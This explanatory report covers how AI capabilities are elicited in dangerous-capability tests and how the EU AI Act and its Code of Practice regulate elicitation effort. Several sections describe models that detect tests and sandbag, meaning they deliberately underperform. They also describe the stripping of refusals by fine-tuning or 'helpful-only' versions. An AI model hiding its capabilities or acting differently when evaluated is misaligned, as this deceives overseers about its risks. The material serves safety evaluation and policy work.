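# How laws and codes specify the effort required to elicit AI model capabilities

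## What eliciting a model's capabilities means, and where the law asks for it

Model elicitation is the technical work of bringing out everything an AI model can do, so that tests measure its capabilities accurately. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for large-scale dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The results depend a good deal on how much elicitation the evaluator does.

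Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a computer. The evaluator sets up a practice server with a known weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves a secret string stored there. In the first run, the evaluator gives the model a description of the server and asks once for the string. The model cannot connect to the server, so it writes a plausible plan, guesses the server's replies and gets the string wrong. In the second run, the evaluator gives the model a command line, instructs it to survey the machine before attacking, and allows thirty attempts. The model retrieves the string on the eleventh. The model did not change between the runs, but an evaluator who stopped after the first would have reported that it could not do the task.

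The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it would get with stronger elicitation. Under-elicitation means doing too little to draw out a model's capabilities during testing, so that the model looks less capable than it is. An effort requirement is any legal provision on how hard an evaluator must try.

### The main techniques

Prompting is the elicitation method that needs the fewest resources. The evaluator rewrites the instructions, adds worked examples, asks for step-by-step reasoning or specifies the format of the answer. These details can change the score, because a model that solves the exercise but gives the answer in the wrong format scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress.

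Tools let a model take actions and see the results. For hacking, they include a command line and perhaps programs that scan networks or take software apart; for biology, they might include a literature search. Scaffolding is the software around the model that lets it plan, use those tools, keep notes and retry. A typical scaffold repeatedly passes the model's commands to the server and returns the output to it. It also saves a summary when the record grows too long and starts again after a dead end. More elaborate scaffolds run several copies of a model and have one check another's work.

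Test-time compute is computing power spent while the model works on a task, either on longer reasoning or on more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in fifty attempts and a 98% chance in two hundred. Whether these higher figures are relevant depends on the task. A hacker sees at once which break-in worked and can ignore the failures, whereas someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks.

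Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. An evaluator might train the model on a few hundred solved hacking exercises to familiarize it with the form of the task. At some point the training stops eliciting abilities the model already has and starts teaching it new ones, and the score then describes a new, more capable model. There is no sharp line between the two, but a large jump in the score after very little training suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

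The last technique is removing refusals. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a refusal in a hacking test counts as a failure even though it reflects the model's safety training, not its skill. Evaluators get around this with prompts that overcome the refusals, fine-tuning, or a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. The techniques also depend on one another, since giving a model 200 attempts at a task doesn't measure its skill if it refuses every time.

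### What a failed test proves

Saying that a model can do something means that it would do it in at least one set-up. One genuine success therefore proves the claim, but a failure rules out only the set-up that the evaluator tried. Let *S*(*e*) be the score that a model reaches under elicitation method *e*, and let *E* be the set of methods that count. The model's capability is the maximum of *S*(*e*) over *E*. A test with method *e*₀ gives a lower bound on that maximum, and the elicitation gap is the maximum minus *S*(*e*₀). Nobody observes the maximum directly, so an evaluator cannot measure the full gap, and can only establish a minimum size for it by trying harder and getting a better score.

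If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p* gives an upper limit on its success rate at 95% confidence. The limit is about 3% after a hundred failures but 26% after ten, so ten failures are weak evidence that the model can't do the task. The limit holds only for the prompt, tools and scaffold used in the test, so a thousand failures without a command line are almost no evidence about what the model would do with one.

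Successes can mislead too. The solution may have been in the model's training data, or a configuration error may have caused the server to leak the string. An evaluator can usually catch such problems by reading the record of the run. Records of failures are also worth reading, to distinguish a model that stumbled over a mistyped command from one that never found the weakness. A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, and giving it more attempts does little to counter this.

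So the strength of a negative result as evidence depends largely on the effort behind it. Somebody still has to choose *E* by deciding which methods count. "Everything anyone could do" is not a usable standard, because an evaluator with an unlimited training budget could turn a weak model into a strong one.

### Why a developer may gain from trying less hard

Developers usually benefit when a model scores low on a test for a dangerous capability, because a low score makes the model easier to release. One example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook of July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign it define measurable tiers of risk and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take corrective action, which can mean restricting use, adding safeguards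 and evaluating again, or withdrawing the model from the market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it a strength that developers set these thresholds in advance, because they then cannot relax their tolerance just before a release. That is right, but developers can still influence the score, most easily by stopping the tests early to keep it low.

This can happen without bad faith. Elicitation takes skilled staff and computing power in the weeks before a release, when both are scarce. Engineers are also more likely to recheck an alarming result than a reassuring one. Yet the same company will readily build the best scaffold it can for a coding benchmark it plans to advertise.

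There is pressure in the other direction, because outsiders test models after release and a developer whose own evaluation missed a serious capability looks careless or worse. The strength of that pressure depends on whether outsiders can run the test. They can test coding ability, but very few people have the expertise and permission to test for biological weapons capabilities, and there may be nobody outside the company who can test a model it uses only internally.

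### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale across the Union, to evaluate those models in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The European Union's July 2026 reform, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and made many other changes, but it did not change Articles 51 and 55. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, contains the same wording.

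Article 55 does not use the word "elicitation", so any duty of effort has to come from interpretation. The argument for such a duty is that the article ties testing to the aim of identifying and mitigating systemic risks, and asking a single question, without tools, of a model that needs a command line identifies very little. The argument against it starts from the word "standardised". A protocol becomes standard once many laboratories have settled on it, and by then better elicitation methods often exist. A provider could run an established benchmark with its fixed prompt and no tools, and argue that this is what the article demands. A difference in wording slightly supports the stricter reading. Article 25(4) of the Act, on suppliers to makers of high-risk systems, uses the milder phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art", as the European Union restated it in 2026, while Article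 55 says only "state of the art". This is weak evidence, since the drafters of such a long act may not have weighed every difference of this kind.

Coverage depends mainly on training compute. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The presumption can be set aside. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the evaluation organisation METR, describes every company above the threshold with a model deployed in the EU as bound by the safety rules unless the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, grants a waiver. The threshold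 counts only training compute, not the test-time compute that can raise a finished model's performance. Because the underlying criterion is capability, which under the Act is to be assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", a provider that disputes its classification has another reason to prefer low scores.

### The Code and those who do not sign it

The Act leaves the detail to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") covers models with systemic risk and names under-elicitation among the uncertainties that a developer's safety margins must allow for. Signing is voluntary. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and Meta among the companies that declined. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way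 to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

Regulators do not have to treat adherence to the Code as proof of compliance. Article 55(2) reserves that "presumption of conformity" for harmonised European standards. Until one appears, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. CSET's 2025 statement that the Code offers this presumption therefore overstates the protection that signing gives. A signatory could follow the Code's provisions on testing and still face a finding that its evaluation fell short of Article 55. This looks unlikely, because the European Commission has announced that it will concentrate its enforcement for signatories on adherence to the Code, which makes the Code's wording on elicitation their effort requirement in practice.

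Under Article 55(2), a company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, expect the company to explain how its measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with those of an approved code. The Commission has set up a route for submitting these explanations. Throughout the model's life, the company may also receive more requests for information, and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A non-signatory can therefore choose another method of elicitation, but it will probably have to justify that method by comparison with the Code's.

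The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 account by Mätzler, a lawyer.

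In the United States, by contrast, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and makes the framework's commitments binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks, as Kodama and Chen note.

An official reading a provider's file under any of these laws may find that a model scored zero on a hacking test. That score could result from one question typed into a chat window or from three months of work by a specialist team, and the only standard in Article 55 for judging whether the test was good enough is the phrase "state of the art". Can lawmakers specify how much effort an evaluator must make, in terms that someone else can check?

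## How much the effort spent changes the measured result

Evaluators have often raised a model's score by tens of percentage points without retraining it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two early examples from hacking tests. Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two groups of exercises in its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, and Google's Project Zero then reached 100% and 76% with simple changes to the software around the model. The second example is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 exercises at high-school level, on which the published score for OpenAI's GPT-4o was at most 40%. The research group Palisade then got 92% from the same model after five weeks' work.

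A small part of that second jump came from fixing the test. According to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), the Palisade team corrected minor faults in the testing software and left out some unsolvable exercises. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) dropped ten exercises from the same set because they were unsolvable. Leaving out ten would raise a score of 40% only to 44%. Better elicitation probably explains most of the rest. These early models were weak by current standards, though, and newer experiments better separate the effects of each technique.

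### Token budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually cap the number a model may use on a task. Until late 2025, raising the cap in hacking tests added cost but made little difference to results, because models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from errors. That changed with the models of November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. The newer models benefited more than older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is usual in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

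The success rate in these tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of roughly 5.4 points per doubling over about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, if a developer had set its danger threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, but a test that stopped at 10 million would put the model below the threshold.

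A low cap on tokens lowers measured performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 post, compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. A model needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A cap on tokens therefore also roughly limits the length of the tasks a model can complete in a test. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

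AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The upper figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026, but the larger budget almost certainly raises the estimate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that AISI's standard cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. AISI keeps the low cap so that it can compare models of different dates. This is sensible for tracking a trend, but results under the cap would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

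Hacking may be a special case, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested other fields with one simple scaffold. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks and added AISI's hacking results, which brought the total to twelve models. Each model made ten runs per task on the five benchmarks, and in half of the runs it was told after each answer whether it was right. The table gives the average gain when the token budget rises from the largest that evaluators commonly publish to the largest tested. A model counts as still improving if, at the largest budget tested, its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

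| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6 of 6 |
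| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none of 6 |
| AISI hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

The two large gains came with a spread of 10 to 11 points around the average, and the mathematics result rests on only twelve problems. The small gains in software also need careful interpretation, because AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both findings can be true because published software evaluations already allow many millions of tokens and so capture most of the improvement. An evaluator who allowed only 64,000 tokens for a software task, a common budget for expert questions, would miss nearly all of that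 improvement.

A large developer can easily afford this testing. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. The hacking row in the table is based on five runs on each of 71 exercises, which would cost about $3,550 per model at that average.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves half of a set of exercises, and the model has a 2% chance of solving each one per attempt. Its expected score is 49.7% with 34 attempts at each exercise and 50.7% with 35. One more attempt per exercise therefore moves the expected score past the developer's threshold, with the same model, prompt and tools.

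| Chance of success per attempt | Score with 1 attempt | Score with 10 | Score with 50 | Attempts needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 69 |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 35 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 14 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | 7 |

Evaluators choose very different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 12 in OpenAI's hacking tests of o3 and o4-mini, 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 in the British and American government tests of OpenAI's o1. The model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would score 22%, 45% and 18% respectively. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had disclosed about their elicitation. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in hacking tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek,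 Z.ai and Alibaba.

A single attempt is a poor measure of what even a strong model can do. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. An evaluator who ran the exercise only once would probably have recorded a failure.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that every exercise is equally hard for the model. Real results are usually lower. An average of 2% across 100 exercises could mean that the model has a 2% chance on each, or that it always solves two and never solves the other 98. Fifty attempts would raise the score to 64% in the first case and leave it at 2% in the second. Models also repeat their mistakes. On three of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues ran, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, even though it had tokens left. OpenAI's researchers fitted a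 curve to the results of their open-weight model gpt-oss on professional-level hacking exercises and estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and only 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or the last, scores fell on most benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues tried a more realistic substitute on multiple-choice biology questions, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model, but this didn't improve results.

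In hacking, the target usually shows whether an attack worked, but it may not allow a second try. Wei and colleagues separate targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that keep track of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. They count many attempts for the first kind and only one for the second. A high score from fifty attempts is therefore good evidence of danger for some attacks and close to irrelevant for others, depending on whose misuse the evaluator has in mind.

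### Scaffolding and tools

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a very small budget. They took Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a freely downloadable model, and allowed eight hours on one high-end graphics chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had no help from experts or from a stronger model. The team tried five methods:

- more attempts at each exercise;
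- more rounds of commands and replies within an attempt;
- letting the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs;
- letting the model redesign its own scaffold.

With one attempt and the original scaffold, the model solved 58% of 36 test exercises from InterCode-CTF. Rewriting the instructions, the most effective method, raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more exercises. Some of the gain came from retrying, since the 58% is for a single attempt, but rewriting also beat plain repetition at the same number of attempts. Against targets whose state carries over between attempts, the attacker could use only improvements made beforehand, which produced smaller gains for the same money.

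In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade tested scaffolds by holding a contest with $7,500 in prizes, in which teams' AI agents had 48 hours to solve 20 hacking exercises. They chose the difficulty so that one of Palisade's own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to develop, and another took 17 hours. Both scored too close to the maximum for the contest to show which was better, but the results do show that hours of work are an unreliable measure of elicitation.

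The agents' scores diverged in a harder contest a week later. The agent with 500 hours of development solved 20 of 62 exercises. An agent that Palisade had built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which had also solved 19 in the first contest, solved 5. About two-thirds of the new exercises required the agent to interact with outside machines, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. An evaluator using Palisade's scaffold would have reported a score of 8% rather than 32%. Teams built their own agents, so differences between the underlying models may account for some of the gap. Still, Palisade's explanation suggests an ordinary kind of under-elicitation, in which a competent team reuses a scaffold that worked well on the last test but doesn't suit the new one.

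Giving a model a tool does not guarantee a better score. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser during hacking exercises, but the model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found useful information by browsing in only 4%.

### Refusals and fine-tuning

Training that removes refusals can raise a model's score from zero to expert level. Anyone can download and retrain gpt-oss, which has open weights, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with no loss of general ability. The released version scored zero on a set of open-ended questions about biological threats because it always refused. After further training, the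 model surpassed the expert score of about 20%.

The rest of the experiment shows that more effort does not always produce the large gains reported elsewhere. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding the browser, and the model remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the original model had never refused, so training could not raise its score by removing refusals. Training on 264 exercises raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error, and the trained model still solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Training on another model's successful runs and sampling several candidate commands at each step added at most four points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach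 the company's "High" danger level in either field.

Millions of dollars probably improved the results much less than $36 had at Princeton because the starting points differed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily to work with tools over many steps, while Wei and colleagues began with an older model and a plain scaffold. An evaluator has less to add when a developer's normal training has already elicited much of a model's capability. But OpenAI was also testing a model that it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and that more elaborate ones have helped in other studies. Their result is therefore strong evidence about retraining, but weaker evidence about other elicitation methods.

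Techniques can also work against each other. When Wei and colleagues doubled the length of their fine-tuning, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice exercises. But its attempts became more alike, and with many attempts it solved fewer exercises than the version with less training. An evaluator who picked the version trained for longer because of its first-attempt score would have picked the wrong one for a test that allowed ten attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists helpful-only versions, access to tools and small changes to a model's weights as ways to reduce underestimates, but how to combine them remains a matter of judgement.

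### Whether scores level off

If scores stop rising beyond a certain budget, lawmakers can specify that budget and be confident that a compliant test captures nearly all of a model's capability. HealthBench scores were flat from 16,000 tokens onward, but every model was still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million, and AISI expects further gains on its simulated networks beyond 100 million. These continued gains are awkward for lawmakers because hacking is one of the fields in which they most want a reliable upper limit. Other fields may be easier, and AISI mentions METR results which suggest that some software tasks do not show the same growth.

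A flat curve also doesn't show that a model has reached its limit, because a different method may still raise the score. On HealthBench, longer runs brought almost no improvement. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten shorter runs and counted the best, the share of medical conversations that met their standard rose from 50% to 78%. The same change raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% and added between three and six points on the mathematics and software benchmarks. Someone without an answer key could not get all of this gain, because they could not always tell which run was best.

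The level at which a curve flattens matters as well. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both stopped improving before the limit. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to go further, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. The point at which curves flatten also shifts between generations. In mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving, so a budget based on the older pair would have been too small for their successors within a year.

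Several researchers prefer a procedure for deciding how much effort is enough to a fixed amount. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and provide evidence that it has stopped. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve still changes with more compute. Either approach could serve as a compliance check, but an evaluator who passed it could still have missed a better elicitation method that they never tried.

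### How quickly the best methods change

Good elicitation practice soon becomes outdated. In mathematics, an early scaffold for FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens, later evaluations commonly allowed 1 million, and the 2026 experiments found further gains up to 10 million. In hacking, a cap that had been harmless for most models began to cause serious underestimates within a few months of November 2025.

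The best way to use a fixed token budget can change from older to newer models. Splitting tokens among several independent runs reliably improved older models' scores, but the benefit shrank with newer releases on all five main benchmarks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. In mathematics, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This result is only suggestive because it comes from six models and twelve problems. Still, a rule written in 2025 to raise scores by requiring ten attempts within a fixed total budget could have been lowering them by 2026.

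Capabilities are also growing quickly, and the measured rate of growth depends on the token budget. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Both estimates used fixed budgets. For models released over the year to mid-2026, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An old test result can therefore mislead both because models have improved and because the evaluator's methods have fallen behind. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, concludes that a claim about a model's capability applies only to the configuration tested unless it comes with a description of the elicitation.

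### Models that recognise tests or underperform

All the techniques so far assume that the model performs as well as it can. If it detects a test and underperforms as a result, statistical estimates based on failed attempts become unreliable, because a hundred failures with the same cause are little better evidence than one.

Models can now often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. Measuring this ability also required elicitation,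 because a fixed set of questions understated it by up to 0.08 for some models.

Models mention that they suspect a test much less often than they can identify one when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's tests of two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, while the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion in about 9% of the records from one evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates of such remarks in its own tests but treats them as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The absence of such remarks in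 the records is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognise the test.

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's behaviour because the model seemed to recognise the test. Most of this research concerns how models behave, such as whether they deceive users, and provides less evidence on whether they hide skills.

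*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on certain tests, and another team tried to tell them apart from honest models. The second team classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once it could train the models. A small amount of training on the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not reliably identify sandbagging. Where this training works, an evaluator can get an accurate score without establishing whether the model was sandbagging. However, the sandbagging models all came from one base model and had been deliberately trained to underperform, so a model that developed the behaviour independently might be harder to correct.

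## The European duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation

The Code sets its general standard for elicitation at the start of Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories promise to ensure that their evaluations have "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must also be at least state of the art, and must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Examples include adapting test-time compute, rate limits (caps on how often a user can query the model), scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The appendix then adds minimum requirements based on attackers' abilities and the model's expected use.

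### What signatories must ensure

The duty concerns the quality of the method, so a signatory that uses state-of-the-art elicitation does not breach Appendix 3.2 merely by missing a capability. A signatory that uses a poor method does breach it, even if its result is correct. The same standard applies to tests by outside evaluators, who also work under Appendix 3.

The duty applies only to the full risk assessment, which signatories carry out before placing a model on the market and repeat after material changes. Between full assessments, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which need not follow Appendix 3. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the results of these light tests determine whether more extensive ones follow. This saves work, but a light test with poor elicitation may fail to trigger the deeper one. The full assessment before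 release limits the harm from such a failure, although a developer could use a model internally for months before then.

The sentence applies "state-of-the-art" to both the level of elicitation and the techniques, which matters because an evaluator can use a good technique with too little effort. For example, a developer might use the best available hacking scaffold but cap it at 1 million tokens per attempt, even though AISI has measured gains well beyond that. The developer would then meet the standard for techniques but probably not for the level of elicitation.

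The word "minimise" describes the elicitation techniques, so the more natural reading is that signatories must choose the state-of-the-art methods that leave the least risk of under-elicitation. Read literally, it would require developers to keep reducing that risk for as long as they could, and no test would ever end. The Code's principle of proportionality, which ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk, supports the more natural reading.

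The glossary defines "deception" broadly, as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Its examples include a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The definition does not depend on intent, so an official need not establish what the model was trying to do. It covers only the model's behaviour, so a developer deliberately weakening its own test counts as under-elicitation instead.

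The glossary defines elicitation more ambitiously than the appendix does. Elicitation is technical work that "systematically" enhances a model's capabilities, so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". The definition applies equally to the model's propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its set-up allows, such as using tools) and effects. The phrase "can likely be attained" is the closest the Code comes to specifying which elicitation methods count, and the word "likely" excludes what might be achieved only with an unlimited training budget.

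It is less clear whether the phrase covers improvements that users will probably discover after release, such as better scaffolds, because "attained" doesn't specify by whom or when. A developer could argue that future improvements fall under the safety margin instead, since the Code's provision on safety margins lists capability gains after the assessment separately from under-elicitation. It seems better for the test to capture what known methods can elicit now and for the margin to allow for later gains.

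### Whether fine-tuning is mandatory

The words "such as" make the list of techniques illustrative. If the drafters had wanted fine-tuning in every evaluation, they could have written "including fine-tuning", because the glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that signatories must treat as the minimum. Measure 3.2, the general provision on evaluations, uses both forms. Evaluations must "include open-ended testing", which makes such testing compulsory, since the glossary's definitions extend to grammatical variations. The same measure offers benchmarks, red-teaming and several other methods only as examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also treats the techniques in Appendix 3.2 as examples.

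One detail of the drafting supports the opposite view, that the elicitation techniques are required as a package. They are joined by "and", whereas Measure 3.1 uses "and/or" to join the items after "such as" in its list of ways to gather background information. This is weak evidence, and requiring every technique would have odd results. For example, evaluators would have to give a model tools even when testing what it knows without them.

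The Code does not require any technique by name, but it can still require fine-tuning for a particular test. gpt-oss scored zero on biology questions entirely because it refused to answer them. A developer that reported this score as a measure of ability would not have minimised under-elicitation. It would have had to remove the refusals, by fine-tuning or some other method. Further training barely improved the same model's hacking, so the developer would have a good case for leaving it out of hacking tests. Suspected sandbagging strengthens the argument for training, because training undid sandbagging in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

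Appendix 3.2 does not set customary practice as its standard, so the fact that few developers report fine-tuning does not by itself justify omitting it. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, only OpenAI's entry lists custom training after the main training run, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not specify which tests used it. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions of its models in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These disclosures are good evidence of what is customary among developers.

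### Best practice, state of the art and best efforts

In the glossary, "best practice" means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose. Depending on the purpose, a signatory can meet a duty to act appropriately by using best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

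Appendix 3.2 settles that choice. A developer that kept to the usual 64,000 tokens for expert questions, for example, might be following best practice but still risk falling short of the Code, because McFadyen and colleagues have shown that larger budgets raise the score. If every signatory used the same weak method, all of them could be in breach.

Taken literally, the definition could require signatories to use a method that nobody has invented. Once all providers adopt the best known method, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art must then be something better. A sensible official at the AI Office would treat the best existing method as state of the art however many companies use it.

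Recital (a) may allow less advanced methods, because signatories accept there that they will often need at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a similar exception in the evaluation measure itself. If a simple but rigorous test showed beyond reasonable doubt that a model was too weak to pose a given level of risk, the developer did not need a more sophisticated one. The final Appendix 3.2 has no such exception, and recitals guide interpretation but do not create exceptions. Even if the exception applied, it would rarely excuse weak elicitation, because a model's failure under weak elicitation proves little about its capabilities. It might cover a model that could not write a working program even with tools and many attempts.

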